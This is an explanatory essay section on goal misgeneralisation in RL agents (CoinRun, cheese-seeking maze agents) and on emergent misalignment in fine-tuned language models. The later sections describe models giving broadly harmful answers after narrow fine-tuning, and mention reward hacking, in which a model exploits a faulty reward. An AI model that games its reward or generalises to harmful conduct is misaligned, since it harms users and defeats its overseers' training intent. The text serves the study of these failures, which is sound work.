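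## Whether a learned shortcut is a learned goal

The models of classifiers explain why a network comes to rely on an easy feature, but they may not explain goal misgeneralisation, even if all the results proved about them are correct. One can question how researchers identify the "simple" goal and whether a wrong label has much in common with a wrong goal. Agents also produce their own training data, unlike classifiers, so the results may not carry over to them.

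### Measuring ease before the result is known

In CoinRun, researchers called "go right" the simple goal only after they had watched agents go right. An informal argument in AI safety discussions is meant to predict which goal an agent will adopt by default. A simple goal takes fewer of a network's weights to specify, so more of them are free to take any value. In a space of three weights, fixing one leaves a plane of solutions, while fixing two leaves only a line. Gradient descent should be more likely to reach the plane. A quantity called the *local learning coefficient* makes this idea precise by measuring a solution's complexity from the geometry of the loss around it, with a lower value for a simpler solution.

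However, the weights specify a policy, not a goal, and a goal that is easy to state can require a complicated policy. Gradient descent also follows a path from its starting point rather than picking solutions at random, so the order in which it learns features can decide the outcome. In the diagonal linear network without conflicting cases, for example, the network relied on the spurious feature because that feature's weight grew first, although the core feature would have fitted the data equally well.

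For classifiers, Harshay Shah and colleagues, Hermann and colleagues, and Marty and colleagues all fixed their measures of ease beforehand. For agents, the nearest equivalent is the saliencies in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which Brown and Young estimated from the agents' choices rather than measuring separately.

The LessWrong post *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength* describes a language model fine-tuned to tell code from prose on data where all the code was in Spanish and all the prose was in English. Given English code or Spanish prose, the model classified by language. The post suggests that language is "in some sense a stronger feature", but calling it stronger only restates the result unless the same strength also predicts the results of other comparisons between features.

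Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, made the measurement first. They test how easily a classifier can extract a feature from a model's internal representations after *pretraining*, the long initial training on general text. They hypothesised that this extractability, together with the evidence in the fine-tuning data, predicts whether the fine-tuned model will use the feature, and they report that it does predict when models rely on spurious heuristics. Extractability corresponds roughly to availability, and the evidence in the fine-tuning data to the conflict share q. An agent that starts from random weights has no pretrained representation to examine, so one would have to train it on each feature separately.

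### From a wrong label to a competent policy

A classifier that follows a shortcut gives one wrong answer, whereas a misgeneralising maze agent chooses a long series of moves that takes it through an unfamiliar maze to the wrong place.

A shortcut can produce goal misgeneralisation if the network separates locating the target from finding a route to it. Route-finding is useful whatever marks the target, and every training level improves it. If the network locates its target by a spurious feature, it uses its route-finding skill to reach the wrong target. The supervised models would then describe how the network learns to locate a target, and would not need to explain how it learns to find routes.

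Latent policy gradients, Brown and Young's model, separates an agent's goal from its competence, because it predicts which object the agent will reach and not how the agent gets there. The model therefore links features to goals, but it assumes the competence that distinguishes goal misgeneralisation from ordinary error.

The CoinRun agent probably lacks such a separation. Its actor kept running through the permeable wall at the end of the level, which suggests a habit of moving right rather than a goal of reaching the end. One could test this by starting the agent in the middle of a level whose end lies to the left. An agent with the goal of reaching the end should move left.

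In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) found further evidence that the coin plays no part in the agent's decisions. They trained an agent on levels with the coin at the far right and let it ask an expert for help when it was unsure what to do. The expert was a second agent trained on levels with randomly placed coins. The first agent rarely asked for help when it met a coin in the middle of a level. It asked most often at the right-hand wall, after it had missed the coin.

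They then trained two more policies to choose at each step whether the agent or the expert should act. The first received the game image. It called the expert in 11.4 per cent of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The second received only the output of the agent's penultimate layer. It called the expert in 6.1 per cent of steps with the coin and 13.4 per cent without it, and it seemed to have learned to call the expert near ledges.

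Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin. An earlier layer might still represent it, but the agent chooses its actions from what reaches the penultimate layer. Their conclusion fits the XOR model, in which the weights for the core feature stay close to their random starting values when conflicting cases are rare enough.

### Inside a maze-solving network

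A maze agent gave a different result. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues examined one of the agents that Koch and colleagues had trained to find cheese. Its network has 3.5 million weights and 15 convolutional layers. The cheese could be anywhere in the maze during the tests, but during training it was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right.

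The routes to the cheese and to the corner usually start with the same moves and then split at what the researchers call a *decision square*. They ran the agent in 10,000 mazes and kept the 5,239 runs in which the maze had a decision square and the cheese was outside the old block. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of these runs. In some of the others it headed for the corner, and in some it reached neither.

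Where the agent went depended on the maze. A logistic regression on three distances correctly predicted whether it would reach the cheese 82.4 per cent of the time, compared with 71.4 per cent for always predicting that it would. The agent was more likely to reach cheese that was near the corner and close to the decision square, both in steps and in a straight line.

A perfect planner would ignore the straight-line distance from the decision square, because it has to walk around the walls. Mini and colleagues infer that the sight of nearby cheese activates the agent's pursuit of it. The evidence for this detail is thin, because leaving out the straight-line distance lowered the accuracy only to 81.7 per cent. The effect of that distance also disappeared in three of 12 similar networks with other training blocks and reversed in one.

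#### Changing the agent's target

About halfway through the network, 128 channels each contain a 16-by-16 map of activations. By looking at these maps, the researchers found 11 channels that were active where the cheese was. To test whether the network uses these channels, they replaced the channels' activations with those from a different maze. The most probable action at the decision square changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the cheese in the other maze was somewhere else. It still changed in 11 per cent when the cheese was in the same place, so the channels also carry a little other information.

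The effect was much smaller when averaged over every free square, since at most squares there is little choice to influence. Replacing the 11 channels with those from a random maze changed the action probabilities by 1.26 per cent on average, compared with 0.54 per cent for 11 randomly chosen channels.

The researchers could redirect the agent by changing a single activation out of 32,768. When they set one value in one cheese channel to +5.5, the agent often went to the matching place in the maze and ignored the real cheese. This worked less well for places far from the route to the top-right corner.

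The measure of success was the geometric mean of the probabilities of each correct move along the direct route to the chosen place. In medium-sized mazes, editing one channel gave 0.647 and editing all 11 gave 0.695. Putting real cheese in the chosen place worked better still, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese.

These experiments are good evidence that the network separates its target from its route-finding. The edit specifies a location but no moves, and the agent still finds its way there around the walls of a new maze. The network had therefore learned the intended goal in a usable form, even though it did not always pursue that goal.

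The network has a separate mechanism for seeking the corner. The researchers calculated a "cheese vector" by subtracting the network's activations in a maze without cheese from those in the same maze with cheese. When they subtracted this vector from the activations, the agent often behaved as if they had hidden the cheese, but adding it did not make the agent seek cheese more. They calculated a similar vector for the corner. Adding that vector drew the agent towards the corner, while subtracting it had no clear effect. Subtracting the cheese vector and adding the corner vector at the same time produced both effects.

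The training conditions help to explain the contrast with CoinRun. Koch and colleagues trained 15 maze networks, placing the cheese within a top-right block that ranged from one square to 15 by 15. The networks with the two smallest blocks did not pursue cheese outside the top-right region. If the cheese is always in the same square, no training level separates it from the corner and q is zero, as in the original CoinRun levels. With a larger block, an agent that stops in the corner misses the cheese in most levels.

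### Several goals instead of the simplest one

Armstrong and colleagues claim that an AI selects the simplest goal compatible with its training data. The network with the five-by-five block does not fit this claim. In training, going to the cheese earned the full reward, but going to the corner did not, because the cheese was often a few squares away. If training selected for reward first and used simplicity only to break ties, the agent would always go to the cheese.

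Supporters of *shard theory* take this result as evidence for their view that reinforcement learning produces several drives, or shards, which become active in different situations. The maze agent would have one shard for cheese, active mainly when cheese is close, and another for the corner. Neither has to earn the maximum reward on its own, because training rewards their combined behaviour.

Critics reply that hardly anyone believes reward comes strictly first and simplicity second. Under that order, a network that memorised the best action for every training situation would always be preferred. The result counts against the idea of a single simplest goal, but most of the solvable models do not predict one. Ridge regression divides the weight between features, the simulated XOR networks keep units for the shortcut after they have learned the core feature, and latent policy gradients adds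 up the values of colour and shape.

These models do leave out the influence of the situation. In latent policy gradients, for example, an object has the same value whether it is near or far. To describe the maze agent, the model would need values that depend on distance.

The evidence also does not settle whether the agent has several goals or one goal with several parts. An agent that weighed the corner's attraction against the cheese's, and discounted distant cheese, could make the same choices. The separate vectors show that the network processes cheese and corner differently, but not whether it switches between two goals or adds up two influences.

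### Complex features kept alongside simple ones

*Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (Du, 2023) reports a supervised experiment that suggests how a network can come to use a simple and a complex feature together. Harshay Shah and colleagues had found that their networks ignored complex features completely, but the simple feature in their data was almost always sufficient. Du made data in which it was more often insufficient.

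Each training picture combined a handwritten digit with a photograph, and the correct label was the photograph's class. One digit appeared only with automobiles and cats, and another only with trucks and dogs. The digit therefore ruled out two of the four classes, but the network needed the photograph to choose between the other two.

In the tests, every digit appeared with every class. The digit 1 had appeared with automobiles and cats in training, and the network classified 99.73 per cent of test pictures containing it as one or the other. It classified nearly all dogs with this digit as cats. The network had used the digit to narrow down the classes and the photograph to choose between vehicle and animal.

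| Network | Correct class | Correct choice between vehicle and animal |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on combined pictures | 49.24% | 96.83% |
| Same network, last layer retrained | 68.12% | 97.55% |
| Trained on photographs alone | 87.75% | 98.30% |

The network learned to distinguish the photographs only where the digit did not determine the label. When Du assigned the labels by digit, the network got 99.24 per cent right and did not use the photographs. This is expected if the network learns each feature from the error that the other features have not yet removed. The retrained network's accuracy of 68.12 per cent also shows that a new last layer cannot fully restore the distinctions between photographs that the digit had made unnecessary.

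The maze agent may have learned in a similar way. Heading for the top right brought it close to the cheese in every training level, and only the last few moves depended on the cheese's exact position. An agent that learned the corner first and then used the cheese to correct the remaining errors would have both tendencies. This is a conjecture, because Du designed the data to produce a hierarchy and studied only classifiers. One could test it by examining the maze network at several points during training to see whether the corner mechanism appears before the cheese channels.

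### Training data that the agent produces

An agent's behaviour affects which situations it encounters and how much it learns from them, whereas a classifier sees conflicting cases at a fixed rate regardless of what it has learned.

Suppose that an agent in a conflicting level goes for the coin with probability p and otherwise follows the proxy. The coin gives a reward of 1 and the proxy gives nothing. As in the logistic loss, let p = 1/(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the agent's preference for the coin. The expected reward is p, and a policy gradient raises m at a rate proportional to

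dp/dm = p(1 − p).

A classifier with the loss −log p would raise m at the rate 1 − p, so the agent's rate, p(1 − p), is p times the classifier's. If the learner chooses correctly in 1 per cent of cases, the classifier's rate is 0.99 and the agent's is 0.0099. The classifier's correction is strongest when it is confidently wrong, but an agent that nearly always runs past the coin rarely receives the reward that would change its behaviour.

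By this calculation, a given conflict share should protect an agent less than it protects a classifier, but other features of reinforcement learning have the opposite effect. An episode in which the agent misses the coin can continue until time runs out, and algorithms such as PPO learn from time steps, not from whole levels. If a successful episode takes 50 steps and a failed one 500, an agent that fails in 2 per cent of levels gets about 17 per cent of its training steps from those failures. A CoinRun agent also hits many misplaced coins by accident on its way to the right, so it receives some reward in conflicting levels.

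These effects may be why a conflict share of 2 per cent made such a difference in CoinRun, but we cannot tell from the supervised models which effect is larger. Brown and Young's model contains the factor p(1 − p) but leaves out the length of an episode. In their mazes, an episode lasts up to 200 steps, and every step that does not reach the goal reduces the reward by 0.1. The model treats a visit to the distractor as a failure, although in the mazes the visit does not end the episode and the agent can still go on to the goal.

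As an agent improves, its learned behaviour can also come into conflict with its reward. Rohin Shah and colleagues, in their paper on goal misgeneralisation, describe an agent rewarded for chopping down trees in a small grid. Trees grow back faster when more of them are left, so the best policy keeps seven or eight standing. A slow agent can chop every tree it reaches without running out. Once it becomes faster, chopping every tree it reaches destroys its source of reward.

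The agents in this experiment first chopped trees regardless of how many remained, and later only when more than six remained. This change from a simpler to a more complex rule looks like simplicity bias, but q also rose during training, because the agents' initial habit was harmless until they became more skilled. A model with a fixed q cannot represent that rise, even if it correctly describes how the network learns from a given set of examples.

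### What pretraining makes available

In a pretrained language model, earlier training has already determined which features are easy to use. Simplicity bias affects that training too. *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers* (Rende, Gerace and colleagues, 2024) showed this for transformers, the type of network that most language models use.

They call a pattern simple if it involves few *tokens*, the words or parts of words that a model processes. They made artificial versions of a collection of Wikipedia articles that preserved only the relationships among a limited number of tokens at a time. They then trained a transformer to fill in missing tokens in the real text and tested it on the artificial versions. For about the first 20 passes through the data, its loss was almost the same on all of them. The loss stopped falling after about 60 passes on the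 versions with only simple patterns, but continued to fall on those with more complex patterns.

They also derived this order for a simplified two-layer transformer. If all the attention weights start at zero, the gradient for the first layer is zero, so only the second layer begins to learn. The second layer by itself captures relationships between pairs of tokens, but more complex relationships require both layers.

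The model kept the complex patterns in this case because the simple ones alone were not enough for predicting text. A pretrained model may therefore have easy access to features that would be very hard to learn from scratch. If so, the number of linear pieces or hidden units a feature needs is a poor guide to what fine-tuning will pick up.

### Emergent misalignment as a test

*Emergent misalignment* is a possible test of the account in large models. Betley and colleagues found that a chat model fine-tuned to write insecure code can also give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Other researchers produced the same effect by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice or risky financial advice.

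Fine-tuning data that contain only bad medical advice fit two rules, "give bad advice about medicine" and "give bad advice about everything", because the data include no case where the rules conflict. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Soligo, Turner, Rajamanoharan and Nanda showed that the general rule is much easier to learn than the narrow one, by measures of efficiency and stability.

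In emergent misalignment, as in the solvable models, two rules fit the same data and training favours the one that is easier by a stated measure. But the solvable models start from random weights, and one can derive which rule the model learns. In a language model, the general rule may be easier than the narrow one because pretraining has already produced a representation of harmful behaviour. The fine-tuning data are also harmful, whereas in goal misgeneralisation the training signal is correct. Emergent misalignment can therefore test how models generalise, but it is not an example of the same failure.

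Zhang and colleagues tried to find a narrower solution by varying the learning rate during training. They fine-tuned a model with 32 billion weights on risky financial advice, using schedules that lowered the rate gradually or repeatedly raised and lowered it. No schedule produced a model that behaved much better on other topics at the same or a lower training loss. This fits the claim that the narrow rule is hard to reach, but the experiment varied only the learning rate, and all the runs may have led to the same solution.

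Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned models on answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. The answers with the most negative votes caused broad misalignment, but so did those with the most positive votes, to a lesser degree. This casts doubt on the idea that such models simply learn a rule to be harmful. Some of the effect may instead come from *catastrophic forgetting*, in which new training overwrites earlier safety training.

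#### Predicting where misalignment spreads

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) predicted the behaviour from measurements on the model before fine-tuning. They averaged its internal activations over the fine-tuning questions, then measured how far the activations for each of 822 other questions lay from this average. After fine-tuning, they had another language model rate how harmful the model's answers to the other questions were.

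Answers were more harmful for questions closer to the fine-tuning data. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. These figures somewhat overstate how well distance predicts harmfulness, because Li and colleagues averaged the ratings over groups of up to 20 questions and reported the layer with the strongest correlation. However, they found the same relationship in many layers.

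The measurement answers the complaint that researchers identify the easy generalisation only after the fact. It is also consistent with the fixed-kernel approximation, in which training on one example affects the model's output on another according to how similar the two are. But it predicts which questions will get harmful answers, not which of two competing rules the model will learn.

Li and colleagues also dispute that there is one general feature of misalignment. Earlier work had found similar directions of misalignment in models fine-tuned on different data. In one model, Olmo 3.1, they confirmed this for medical and financial advice, where the directions had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but the similarity between the directions for medical advice and insecure code was −0.04.

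They then removed directions from the activations of the model trained on medical advice. Removing that model's own direction lowered its share of misaligned answers from 4.48 to 1.30 per cent, but removing the direction from insecure code raised it to 15.28 per cent. Rewriting the same content as code instead of advice, or the other way round, roughly halved misalignment on average. How easily a model learns "general misalignment" therefore depends on the dataset and its format, so it is hard to treat general misalignment as a single feature with a fixed availability.

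The distance measure can fail even when the questions change only slightly. Adding random tokens to the end of a question often changed the harmfulness of the answers considerably, and distance did not predict these changes. A direction that Li and colleagues fitted to the harmfulness ratings did better, with rank correlations between 0.53 and 0.75. But fitting it required ratings of the fine-tuned model, so it cannot predict the outcome of fine-tuning in advance.

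*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes misaligned models that at first seemed to recover after training on just a few harmless examples. The researchers later found that differences in answer length explained most of this rapid recovery. When they made the lengths similar, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. One therefore has to rule out simpler features of the data before treating such a change as evidence about a model's goals.

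None of this yet shows how the account applies when a language model produces its own training data. Li and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning on fixed answers and left reinforcement learning to future work. They cite MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), who found emergent misalignment after reinforcement learning in which the model exploited a faulty reward (reward hacking). A test of goal misgeneralisation would need a similar experiment with a correct reward that the model could earn by pursuing either of two goals.
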